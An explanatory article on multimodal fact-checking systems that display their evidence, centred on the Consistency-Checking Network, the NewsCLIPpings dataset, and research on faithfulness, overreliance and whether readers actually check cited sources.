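# Multimodal fact-checking systems that show their evidence

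## What these systems do and the terms needed to follow them

A multimodal fact-checking system is a computer program that judges claims made in more than one medium. Most often it judges an image-text claim, which is a claim expressed by an image and its accompanying text together, such as a news photograph with a caption. The system searches the web for text and images that bear on the claim (the evidence) and gives a verdict, which is a label such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. Some systems also show the evidence to the reader, who can then check what the verdict rests on and reject the verdict when it is wrong. Their designers call this property inspectability.

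Multimodal claims are common. In *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) examined 9,255 real-world claims from a fact-checking dataset. About 29% either contained an image, video or audio recording or required reasoning across media to check, and most of these involved images.

Whether an inspectable system does its job depends on three separate things: whether its verdict is accurate, whether the evidence it shows is what produced the verdict, and whether readers use that evidence well.

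### One claim from start to finish

*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2022) begins with a photograph of David Cameron, the former British prime minister, giving a speech. The caption reads "David Cameron speaks during a campaign visit to Frinton-on-Sea Essex", but the photograph is from Jamaica. The pair comes from a dataset called NewsCLIPpings and never circulated as a rumour. The dataset's makers used software to match real news photographs with real captions from other stories, so that researchers would have many convincing mismatches with known answers.

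Most systems of this type follow roughly the same steps, and the Cameron pair can serve for all of them.

1. State the claim. Here it is that this photograph shows Cameron campaigning in Essex. The 2022 system receives the image and caption ready-made. Akhtar and colleagues treat finding the claim as a stage in its own right, because on social media the words may sit inside a meme or in the soundtrack of a video.
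2. Search from the image for text. A reverse image search starts from a picture and returns pages where it, or one like it, appears. The system collects captions and page titles from those pages, along with names and topics that the search service associates with the picture. For Cameron it found "David Cameron speaking in Kingston, Jamaica" and "David Cameron addressing Jamaica's parliament", and a list of names that included Jamaica and Andrew Holness, a Jamaican politician.
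3. Search from the text for images. The caption becomes an ordinary image query. The results need not show the same event, but they give some idea of what pictures usually accompany such a caption.
4. Compare like with like: the caption with the text from step 2, and the photograph with the images from step 3.
5. Give a verdict. The 2022 system has two labels, "pristine" and "falsified", and it chose "falsified", correctly.
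6. Show the evidence, so that a reader can see the references to Jamaica beside the caption about Essex.

The comparison is difficult. Cameron's name appears in both the caption and the evidence, so a program that only counted shared names would find support for the claim. The search also returned loosely related material, including the names of Tony Blair and the 2020 Jamaican general election. The system has to detect that the place is different, which is the only difference that matters.

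The Cameron photograph is an out-of-context image, meaning an unaltered image presented with text that misstates what, where, when or whom it shows. Forensic methods would not help here because they search the image, or the camera data stored with it, for traces of tampering, and they should find none. The caption is also genuine, but it was written for a different photograph. The pairing is false, and examining the image or the caption alone may not show this. Akhtar and colleagues therefore distinguish detecting manipulated content from detecting content used out of context.

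Sometimes a careful viewer can spot a mismatch between the picture and the words without a search, but this does not happen often enough to rely on. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people saw NewsCLIPpings pairs without any evidence and recognised only 35% of the false ones.

### What a system can show

The simplest evidence a system can show is the set of items it retrieved. A reader can open the page behind the Kingston caption, see whether it carries the same photograph, and judge whether the publisher is reliable. But the reader can't tell from the retrieved items alone which of them affected the verdict. A list of twenty links may include one to the decisive caption and nineteen to irrelevant pages.

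Ranking the items partly fixes this. The 2022 system gives each piece of evidence an attention weight, a number for how strongly that item counts in the comparison, and highlights the items with the highest weights. A reader short of time can start with the top item, and can become suspicious if it has nothing to do with the claim. But the weight doesn't show whether an item supports or contradicts the claim. Abdelnabi and colleagues found high weights on supporting items when the pair was genuine and on contradicting locations when it was false, so the reader still has to work out what a highlighted caption implies.

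A written explanation supplies that missing inference. In later systems, a multimodal model (one that takes both images and text as input) may write something like, "The photograph appears on pages about Cameron's visit to Jamaica, so it does not show a campaign stop in Essex." The reader can check each statement against the evidence and whether the conclusion follows. The system writes the explanation, so it is distinct from the evidence and can be fluent even when the evidence is poor or absent. Akhtar and colleagues also describe a narrower kind of justification that marks the misleading part of the claim, which here would be the words "Frinton-on-Sea Essex".

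The fullest display records every step: the queries, the pages returned, the pages the system discarded, and the intermediate judgments. This record helps readers find where an error entered. For instance, the 2022 system discards any page whose title is not in English, so if a photograph had appeared only on Spanish-language sites, the list of captions would be empty. A reader who saw only the final evidence could not tell whether the photograph was obscure or the system had discarded good sources, but a log of the search would show which. The drawback is that the log is long, and reading it may take almost as much work as doing the search without the system.

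### Whether the evidence is the reason

Faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed evidence or explanation actually produced the verdict. It is easy to confuse with truth or relevance. The Kingston caption is true and relevant, and it would persuade most people that the Essex caption is wrong, but the program may not have used it to reach its verdict.

The 2022 system bases its verdict on comparisons between the claim and the evidence, combined with a score for how well the photograph and caption fit each other. That score comes from a model called CLIP, which uses no evidence. The score could in principle have tipped the Cameron verdict to "falsified" while the screen displayed a good caption from Jamaica.

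Shortcuts in the data are another possible cause. Because the genuine pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from published news, a web search may return the article in which a pair first appeared. A program could then learn to answer "pristine" when it finds an exact match and "falsified" otherwise, without comparing places or people. Abdelnabi and colleagues recognised this risk and removed exact matches from the same website. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points, which suggests that the system did not rely mainly on the shortcut overall, but does not show what decided any single verdict.

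A more direct test is to delete the displayed item, run the system again, and see whether the verdict changes. But if two captions both mention Jamaica, deleting one may not change the verdict, even though both contributed to it.

The gap can be wider with written explanations, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a verdict it reached in some other way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on people who make decisions with the help of AI. They note that explanations can oversimplify or misstate the system's decision, and they cite work on cases where the system's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

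A reader who only wants to know where Cameron was speaking can check the Kingston caption, whether or not the program used it. But deciding whether to trust the program on the next claim requires faithful evidence, including evidence that exposes a flaw in the program. If the verdict had depended on the stray mention of Tony Blair, a reader making that decision would be better off seeing that.

### What readers do with a verdict

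A verdict is right or wrong, and a reader accepts or rejects it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out the four outcomes this way:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Verdict is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The two errors have separate rates:

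Overreliance rate = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all wrong verdicts shown

Underreliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts shown

A reader who sees ten wrong verdicts and accepts eight has an overreliance rate of 80%, regardless of how many right verdicts they also saw. The rate expected from guessing depends on the number of possible answers. With two labels, a person who ignores the system and guesses will match half of its wrong verdicts by chance, for a rate of 50%. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants mazes with four possible exits partly to lower that rate to 25%.

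Overreliance percentages from different experiments are not always comparable. Raees and Papangelis count only correct first answers that people abandoned because of the AI, and divide by all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Suppose a reader judges some claims alone and then sees ten wrong verdicts from the AI. The reader had already made the same mistake on four of them and keeps those answers. On the other six, the reader had been right but switches to the wrong answer on three. The rate defined above, the share of wrong verdicts the reader accepts, is seven out of ten, or 70%. If the reader also initially disagreed with six right verdicts, there were twelve disagreements, and the Raees and Papangelis formula gives three out of twelve, or 25%. The lower figure isolates the AI's influence, but the higher one is closer to what matters when evidence is shown to help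 readers catch errors, because it includes every error the reader missed.

Accuracy with help, the share of final answers that are correct, is the most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Taken alone it conceals both kinds of error. Write *a* for the system's own accuracy, *O* for the overreliance rate and *U* for the underreliance rate. With two possible labels,

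accuracy with help = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*).

Many combinations of *O* and *U* give the same total. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe a system that is right on seven recommendations out of ten. A person who accepts all ten is 70% accurate but has an overreliance rate of 100%, because they accept all three wrong recommendations. A person who accepts only four, all of them right, is also 70% accurate, but has an overreliance rate of zero because they reject the three wrong recommendations along with three right ones.

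The same thing can happen when researchers compare two designs. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding two kinds of explanation to that system. The overreliance and underreliance rates below follow from their figures.

| | Recommendations accepted | Accuracy with help | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One explanation | 30% | 60% | 0% | 57% |
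| Another explanation | 90% | 60% | 100% | 14% |

If an experiment reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good, even though people accepted every error under one of them. This problem grows as systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reader who accepts its verdicts without looking at the evidence will also be right 95% of the time.

In practice, interventions that reduce either overreliance or underreliance on AI seem to increase the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises an experiment on disinformation in which written explanations could make non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. It also cites work in which showing people several transparent steps could reduce overreliance but risked increasing underreliance.

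A stricter standard is complementary performance, in which a person and a system together are more accurate than either alone. If the system scores 70% and the reader 60%, the pair has to beat 70%. (Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" more loosely, for beating the system alone.) A reader who accepts every verdict can't meet this standard, because the pair then scores the same as the system. Rejecting too many verdicts also rules it out. With two labels and a system that is 90% accurate, a person has to accept more than 80% of its verdicts to have any chance of improving on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports from earlier research that human-AI teams often do worse than one of their members alone.

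*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reasonably objects to grading people by outcome in this way, because two cases may look identical to the person deciding, yet accepting the AI's advice counts as appropriate in one and as a mistake in the other. It proposes asking instead whether the AI could be *expected* to do better than the person on that case. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time acts reasonably in deferring to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the system is wrong. The overreliance rate is therefore best read as a measure of how often the AI's errors got through, not of whether readers were careless.

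Showing evidence is supposed to help readers tell wrong verdicts from right ones before they decide. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that this can work when checking an answer is much easier than doing the task. In their largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's proposed route was highlighted than when they saw only its answer, but highlighting made no difference in the small and medium mazes. Checking the evidence about an image also seems much easier than finding it, since reading a caption takes seconds and tracing a photograph takes much longer. But errors may be harder to spot than in the mazes, where a wrong route visibly ran through a wall, because the evidence shown with a wrong verdict may look sound.

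## Why designers and fact-checkers want the evidence shown

The case for showing evidence has five steps.

1. Some verdicts are wrong.
2. A reader who sees only a verdict usually can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.
3. Evidence gives the reader something to check the verdict against.
4. The reader's trust can then follow the merits of each verdict instead of the reputation of the system.
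5. Readers who find a wrong verdict can reject or correct it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues, who designed one such system, warn that relying too heavily on automated tools could give people an "unwanted sense of security", partly because false pairs are rarer in real life than in test data. Their system correctly labelled 84.8% of false pairs and 84.5% of genuine pairs in a test with equal numbers of each. At those rates, if only 50 of 1,000 pairs were false, it would catch about 42 of them but also flag about 147 genuine ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The researchers also note that evidence goes out of date and that attackers may rephrase a claim or alter an image to fool the system. They want people to stay involved and the system to help them inspect the evidence quickly.

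A reader who saw only the word "falsified" would have to know the subject or repeat the search to tell the 42 correct warnings from the 147 false alarms. The third step of the argument is that showing the evidence removes that need, and most objections to the argument are to this step.

### Trust without error correction

Trust and error correction are separate benefits, because a system can raise trust without helping anyone find a mistake. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, which is what people actually do.

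Suppose designers add a list of reputable sources to a system that is usually right. Readers don't open the sources, but the list reassures them, so they accept more verdicts, both right and wrong. Their accuracy can then rise along with their overreliance, as in the earlier table. A trust questionnaire and a count of correct answers would both show an improvement, even though readers were catching fewer of the system's errors.

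Written explanations carry the same risk. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations may give people unwarranted confidence.

### What fact-checkers say they need

Professional fact-checkers publish under their own names, so they have a practical reason to care about error correction. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten of them in June and July 2024. The participants worked in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas and had two to twelve years of experience. In video calls of about an hour, the researchers asked each person how they had checked a recent claim, which automated tools they used, and what those tools would have to explain. They coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview.

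Eight of the ten participants said an explanation must give the sources behind a verdict. An American investigative journalist said she would open each one to check that it supported what the AI had written. Participants also wanted the tool to point to the exact part of the evidence that mattered, such as a passage in a document or a few frames of a video, because this would save them time and give them something to show their own readers.

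A list of sources would still not be enough for fact-checkers, who expect readers to be able to repeat their checks. A Polish fact-checker described spelling out which website to visit, which database to open and which page to read. Warren and colleagues conclude that an automated system would need to report its search terms, the sources it consulted and why it selected some of them. This is close to the full search log described earlier. They observe that most explainable systems justify the verdict but leave out the search.

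Participants also wanted to know why a system was uncertain. Several could not interpret the percentages that existing tools attach to verdicts; one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a 70% score alone would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for it, such as the key report coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. When evidence is missing, a useful tool would identify what is missing so that the fact-checker could ask an official or an academic.

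The fact-checkers look for primary sources, such as court documents, official data and original recordings, and some avoid citing news articles because these add interpretation. Automated systems mostly retrieve news articles, Wikipedia pages and existing fact-checks. A fact-checker who traces a verdict to its source may therefore find a page they would not accept as evidence.

The participants disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful to how the tool works. Three would accept an easy-to-follow explanation even if it did not reflect the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried that the tool might make up its account of how it worked. Fact-checkers' published articles are not complete records of their research either. One participant said that research can be chaotic, while the article has to proceed step by step.

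These requests fit the argument for inspectability well, especially the third step. But the sample is small, the interviews were all in English, and they covered automated tools in general, not just those for image-text claims. They also record what professionals say they want, which may differ from what helps them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople, but not journalists, identify false information.

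### The cost of checking

Checking a system's verdict might take as long as fact-checking the claim without it. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, is about this problem. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't make this possible.

Their model for a useful explanation comes from computer science, where some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. Good evidence would likewise be quick to check, even if it took a long time to find.

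Whether highlighted evidence settles a question depends on the question. If a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it can highlight the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, and the reader needs nothing more. If it is asked whether a film review is positive, it can highlight praise for the special effects even though the rest of the review is damning. The second highlight doesn't settle the question, but it looks the same to the reader as the first.

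Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the advice, and the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two working alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair did better than either alone. The other three showed a gain that also appeared, or may have appeared, without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

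Readers can easily check the system's answer for some image-text claims but not for others. If the evidence includes the same photograph on a reliable page about Jamaica, the reader can reject the Essex caption almost as quickly as they can confirm Einstein's birthplace. If the search finds nothing and the system answers "pristine" anyway, the reader has nothing to check, and not finding a contradiction doesn't show that the caption is right. Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in mazes, where a highlighted route that runs through a wall is certainly wrong, but another route may still exist.

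A system can also show bad evidence for a correct verdict. A reader who sees that the displayed pages are irrelevant may wrongly reject the verdict. A more careful reader will suspend judgment and start the search again, so the system will have saved no time.

A simple calculation shows when checking pays. Let *w* be the time it takes to investigate a claim unaided, *v* the time it takes to read the evidence, and *s* the share of claims that the evidence settles. A reader who always looks at the evidence first, and investigates only the claims it leaves open, spends on average

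*v* + (1 − *s*)*w*

per claim. This is less than *w* whenever *v* is less than *s* × *w*. If an investigation takes 30 minutes and the evidence settles six claims in ten, reading it saves time as long as it takes less than 18 minutes. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite estimates that a manual fact-check takes anywhere from less than an hour to many days, which leaves a lot of room. The evidence doesn't have to settle every claim, and Fok and Weld agree that partial verification can be enough if it lowers the cost sufficiently. So the objection limits the argument to claims for which a search turns up something decisive, and for out-of-context images that will often be an earlier appearance of the same photograph.

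### Whether readers can judge the sources

The calculation depends on readers knowing when evidence has settled a claim, and many may not. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whom Fok and Weld cite, found a similar condition in group problem-solving, where people who could not find the answer themselves must know enough to recognise it when someone else presents it.

The most worrying evidence comes from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Media literacy courses commonly teach people to look up doubtful stories online, but across five experiments, people who searched online to evaluate false news became more likely to believe it. *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, a summary on the science-news site Scimex, reports that in one experiment with 3,006 participants, those encouraged to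 search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true than those who did not search. This is a relative increase, so if 30 people in 100 believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching.

Aslett and colleagues report that the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. Searching also consistently raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, but its effect on belief in true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. These results suggest that the quality of what people found mattered at least as much as the act of searching.

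*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* describes a study with the opposite result, in which 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. After searching, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they found the speakers less credible. That study was much smaller and compared the same people before and after searching. The two findings are compatible, since people had probably published many good rebuttals of well-known COVID-19 falsehoods by then, while a recent false story may have none.

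Aslett and colleagues' findings may not apply to fact-checking systems, because they tested people's own searches, whereas a system selects the evidence for its users. This helps only if the system selects better than a search engine does. Abdelnabi and colleagues' system gets its evidence from Google, so it is limited by the same gaps in what the web contains. They acknowledge that websites may contradict each other or carry misinformation, but they did not observe this in NewsCLIPpings. Its mismatches are artificial, so nobody had published pages supporting them, as people do for real rumours.

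A better reply is that some evidence about images requires little judgment of the source. If a web page's date is genuine and it shows a photograph published a year before the event in the caption, the caption is wrong, even if the page's reporting is poor. This covers claims about when a photograph was taken, but claims about who or what it shows usually depend on the publisher's word, so readers need help judging the publisher. The fact-checkers in the interviews wanted tools to explain how reliable a source is, but Warren and colleagues knew of no explainable fact-checking tool that did so.

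### Sources that nobody opens

Even readers who could judge a source may not look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given links drawn at random from other people's questions instead of relevant ones.

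Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust above the level for answers with none, but the main text supports this less clearly. The direct comparison described there covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked, and they trusted those about as much as answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

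The chatbot wrote its answer first, and the program then ran a web search on that answer and attached the top results as citations. Even the relevant citations therefore played no part in producing the answer, yet they made people trust it more. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the additional trust was deserved.

Most of this trust did not come from reading the sources. Participants hovered over a citation for just under 10% of the answers that had one, and hovering revealed only the web address. Warren and colleagues (2026) cite another experiment in which people opened sources 22–28% of the time.

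The argument for showing evidence has an internal difficulty, because raising trust may reduce error correction. Ding and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Annette Baier the idea that to trust someone is, in part, to stop monitoring them. If showing sources raises trust, it may also make people less likely to check those sources.

Readers don't have to check every verdict, as long as they check the ones most likely to be wrong. Checking one verdict in ten at random can catch at most about a tenth of the errors, while checking the same number of suspicious verdicts could catch far more. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the checking may have caused the doubts; the data don't show which. Doubt is only useful if readers mainly doubt the wrong verdicts, and they may not doubt a wrong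 verdict that comes with a tidy list of sources.

Designers can also make checking easier by placing the relevant passage beside the verdict instead of behind a link. A fact-checker who opens every source before publishing also protects readers who don't check the sources themselves. The objection is therefore most serious when a system gives its verdicts directly to the public.

### What the argument predicts

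If the argument is right, readers who see a verdict with its evidence should accept fewer wrong verdicts (overreliance) than readers who see the verdict alone, without rejecting more right ones (underreliance). If overreliance falls from 70% to 50% but underreliance climbs from 20% to 40%, the evidence has probably just made readers more suspicious. If overreliance rises while underreliance falls, the evidence has made them more trusting.

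The objections suggest that showing evidence should help most when the evidence can settle the claim quickly, readers can judge the sources, and the layout gets people to read them. The benefit should shrink or disappear when researchers replace the evidence with irrelevant pages. If readers accept just as many verdicts with irrelevant pages as with good ones, the content of the evidence is not guiding them.

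Testing this requires an experiment that includes wrong verdicts and randomly assigns people to see the evidence or not. Comparing readers who chose to open the evidence with those who didn't would not be enough, because the ones who opened it may have been more doubtful to begin with.

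## How the Consistency-Checking Network ranks evidence from the web

The Consistency-Checking Network (CCN) is the system that judged the Cameron photograph. Abdelnabi and colleagues published the system in 2022 with the stated goal of building "an inspectable method" for checking photographs and captions against the web. A search can return dozens of items for one photograph-caption pair, and CCN ranks them by attention weight. The researchers also ran two studies in which people used this evidence to judge pairs.

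### The pairs CCN learned from

CCN learned from NewsCLIPpings, the dataset of mismatched news photographs and captions. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, started from genuine pairs published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. For each caption, their software looked for a convincing photograph from a different story, using one of four methods:

- a photograph whose content fits the words of the caption;
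- a photograph whose own caption has a similar meaning but names different people or places;
- a photograph of a person named in the caption, taken in a different setting;
- a photograph of the same kind of scene at a different event.

For instance, the last method matched a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake with a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile.

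Luo and colleagues took two steps to keep the pairs from being too easy to classify. Every caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so the caption alone doesn't show whether a pair is false. In half of the false pairs, CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, rates the wrong photograph at least as highly as the right one.

The version that CCN uses has 71,072 pairs for training and 7,264 for the final test. Some of the "false" pairs may not mislead anyone. Luo and colleagues showed 100 false pairs to crowd workers, with five workers judging each pair. For 31 of the pairs, none of the five recognized that the pair was false. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of those 31 could be solved with more knowledge of the people and events. That leaves about ten in which even a well-informed person might find nothing wrong. Researchers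 still use the dataset. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) tests its method on the same pairs and takes its evidence from the collection made for CCN.

### Collecting evidence in both directions

CCN searches from the photograph for text and from the caption for images, as it did for the Cameron pair.

CCN searches for the photograph through a Google service that returns up to 20 results and a list of entities, which are names and topics associated with the picture. A program looks for the photograph on each page by its web address or by a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. It then copies the photograph's caption on that page, any descriptive text attached to the image, and the page title. A second search uses the caption being checked and returns up to ten images. CCN also records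 the website that each image or piece of text came from.

CCN's training data doesn't label which of these items are relevant. It includes only the pair, the evidence and the correct verdict, so CCN must learn from many examples which kinds of evidence to give weight to. The collected evidence also has gaps. If the reverse image search doesn't find the photograph, there are no captions to compare, and the list of entities may contain only generic descriptions of the picture.

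### Four memories and the attention formula

CCN stores the evidence in four lists, called memories. The first holds the retrieved images, described mainly by the objects in them, and the second holds the same images, described by the type of place they show. The third holds the entities, and the fourth holds captions and page titles. When Abdelnabi and colleagues put images, captions and entities into one memory instead, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.7%.

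Before any comparison, existing neural networks turn each item into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items have similar numbers. CCN then adds information to these vectors. For an image, it adds the number of object labels the image shares with the claim's photograph. For text, it records whether the item and the claim's caption have a name in common. It also adds a learned code for the item's website, because some sites may be more useful than others.

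CCN then performs the same calculation in each memory. It first scores every item against the claim. If *q* is the vector for the claim's photograph or caption and *a*ⱼ is the vector for item *j*, the score is

*s*ⱼ = *q* · *a*ⱼ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The scores become attention weights through a formula called softmax:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)].

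Here exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

One false pair in Abdelnabi and colleagues' paper has the caption "Smoke rises following an Israeli air strike in Gaza City". The search found a caption about smoke rising after an American-led airstrike on the Syrian town of Kobani, another about Kurds fleeing the town, and a third about a former Kurdish sniper. Suppose their scores were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are then about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The caption about smoke over Kobani would get two-thirds of the weight, and a reader who looked at it first would immediately see that Gaza City was the wrong place. CCN did give its highest weight to the most similarly worded caption in this case, and it correctly classified the pair as "falsified".

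The weights are relative, so a high weight doesn't mean an item is good evidence. Scores of −5, −6 and −7 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a search returns only irrelevant pages, the weights still add up to 1 and some page still ranks first.

A high weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. CCN makes a second vector for each item, *c*ⱼ, and the memory's output is

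*o* = *q* + *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ.

Suppose the top item's second vector has the value 0.1 for one number in the output, and the runner-up's has the value 1. The top item adds 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.07, to that number, and the runner-up adds 0.24 × 1, or 0.24. The runner-up therefore has more than three times the effect on that number, despite its lower weight.

### From comparisons to a verdict

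The fifth component is CLIP, which Abdelnabi and colleagues first trained separately to tell genuine pairs from false ones. They then froze its weights and passed its output to CCN.

The final classifier receives five vectors, one from each memory and one from CLIP. It rescales them, joins them end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, which outputs the probability that the pair is false.

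An attention weight ranks an item only within its own memory. A caption with a weight of 0.3 may still have mattered more than an entity with a weight of 0.9, because the weights don't show how much the classifier drew on each memory. The CLIP component has no items to rank, so the display can't show its influence. Adding CLIP raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.6%. This small gain may mean that CLIP seldom decided the verdict, or that it corrected many verdicts and spoiled nearly as many others.

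### What the accuracy figures show

The finished CCN gave the correct verdict on 84.7% of the test pairs, where guessing would score 50%. CLIP without any evidence scored 66.1%. A simple method that compared the claim with the evidence and averaged the results, without CCN's learned attention, scored 70.6%. Later systems have scored higher than CCN on the same pairs.

The gap of nearly 19 points over CLIP probably overstates the value of evidence, because Luo and colleagues had used the same version of CLIP to make the false pairs difficult. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) used a larger version and reached 80.7% without evidence and about 90% with it, a gap of about nine points.

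Abdelnabi and colleagues also removed one type of evidence at a time from an early version of CCN, which scored 73.5% with everything in place.

| Evidence available to the early version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All types | 73.5% |
| Without entities | 71.8% |
| Without images | 62.5% |
| Without captions | 57.4% |

Captions and images both mattered a great deal, and the entities may have largely repeated what was in the captions. Rescaling each component's output before the classifier raised the early version's accuracy to 84.2%, so the drops might be larger or smaller in the final system.

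Abdelnabi and colleagues removed exact matches from the same website because finding the original article during training offered the shortcut described earlier, though a person checking facts would want to find it. They removed matches only for genuine pairs, using perceptual hashes to match images and comparing captions while ignoring punctuation and capitalization. This lowered accuracy, but later improvements to CCN made up for the loss. The researchers also trained a model on the evidence without the claim. It scored 53.4%, close to guessing, so the evidence doesn't reveal the answer unless the system compares it with the claim.

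Even with the filter, a system can use a subtler shortcut, because the evidence may still include a near-copy of the photograph from another website or the same news agency's caption in slightly different words. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that search engines often return the same or closely related items for genuine pairs, because the four news outlets are so popular. They reduced each pair and its best evidence to six similarity scores, and simple classifiers trained on those scores did about as well as far more complex systems. One kept a high accuracy after training on only 710 pairs. A system can therefore do well on this dataset by judging whether a pair is genuine from how similar its evidence is, without checking who, where or when. Their models did worse when someone had changed a name, date or place in the caption.

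This doesn't prove that CCN follows such a rule, but its accuracy on NewsCLIPpings can't rule it out. When "Kobani" is highlighted beside a caption about Gaza, the system may have detected only that the evidence was not very similar to the claim, though a reader will naturally assume it detected that the location was wrong.

### Two studies with people

In their first study, Abdelnabi and colleagues recruited eight experienced, native English-speaking crowd workers to judge 100 randomly chosen image-caption pairs, 52 of them false. The workers saw each pair with all its evidence, then said whether the caption matched the image and what had helped them decide. They were not allowed to search for anything else. They averaged 81.0% accuracy, and the best worker scored 89%. CCN scored 80% on the same pairs.

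The second study tested the ranking. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose another 100 pairs, half of them false, that had at least eight items of each type of evidence. One group of eight workers saw the four items of each type with the highest attention weights and averaged 86.2%. A separate group of eight saw the four with the lowest weights and averaged 77.7%.

The table sets these results beside those of Luo and colleagues, whose workers judged 200 other pairs without evidence.

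| What workers saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on false pairs | Accuracy on genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence (2021) | 65.6% | 35.0% | 96.2% |
| All evidence | 81.0% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Highest-attention evidence | 86.2% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Lowest-attention evidence | 77.7% | 76.0% | 79.5% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues take the rise from 65.6% to 81.0% as a sign that the evidence helps. It probably does, but the two groups judged different pairs and answered different questions. Luo and colleagues asked, "Could this image belong to the given caption?", which encourages workers to say yes whenever the match is merely possible. This may partly explain why their workers accepted nearly everything.

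The workers with evidence caught far more false pairs, but they also wrongly rejected about 18% of the genuine ones, compared with about 4% for the workers without evidence. Half the pairs were false. If only one in twenty were false, as in the earlier calculation of CCN's false alarms, the same rates would make the workers without evidence more accurate overall, at 93% against 82%. People would probably become less suspicious if false pairs were rare, so this is not a forecast. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the workers' improvement came from better judgment and how much from greater suspicion.

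The ranking study is easier to interpret because both groups judged the same pairs and answered the same question. The group shown the highest-attention evidence did 8.5 points better on both false and genuine pairs. Greater suspicion alone would have improved results on false pairs and worsened them on genuine ones, so these workers were better at telling the two apart. The groups were small, but if the spreads reported in the paper are standard deviations across workers, the overall gap is about three times its standard error and unlikely to come from a chance difference between the groups.

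Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest that people did better with a selection of the evidence (86.2%) than with all of it (81.0%). The comparison is unfair because the pairs in the ranking study all had plenty of evidence, while those in the first study did not. Showing another group all the evidence for the ranking study's pairs would have settled the question.

The more serious limit in judging whether inspectability works is that neither the paper nor its supplement mentions showing workers CCN's verdict. As described, the workers judged each pair from the evidence, with no verdict to accept or reject, so the study can't be used to calculate overreliance or underreliance. It measures how informative the evidence is. People need informative evidence to catch errors, but it may not be enough, because someone who would reach the right answer from the evidence alone might still go along with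 a wrong verdict displayed above it.

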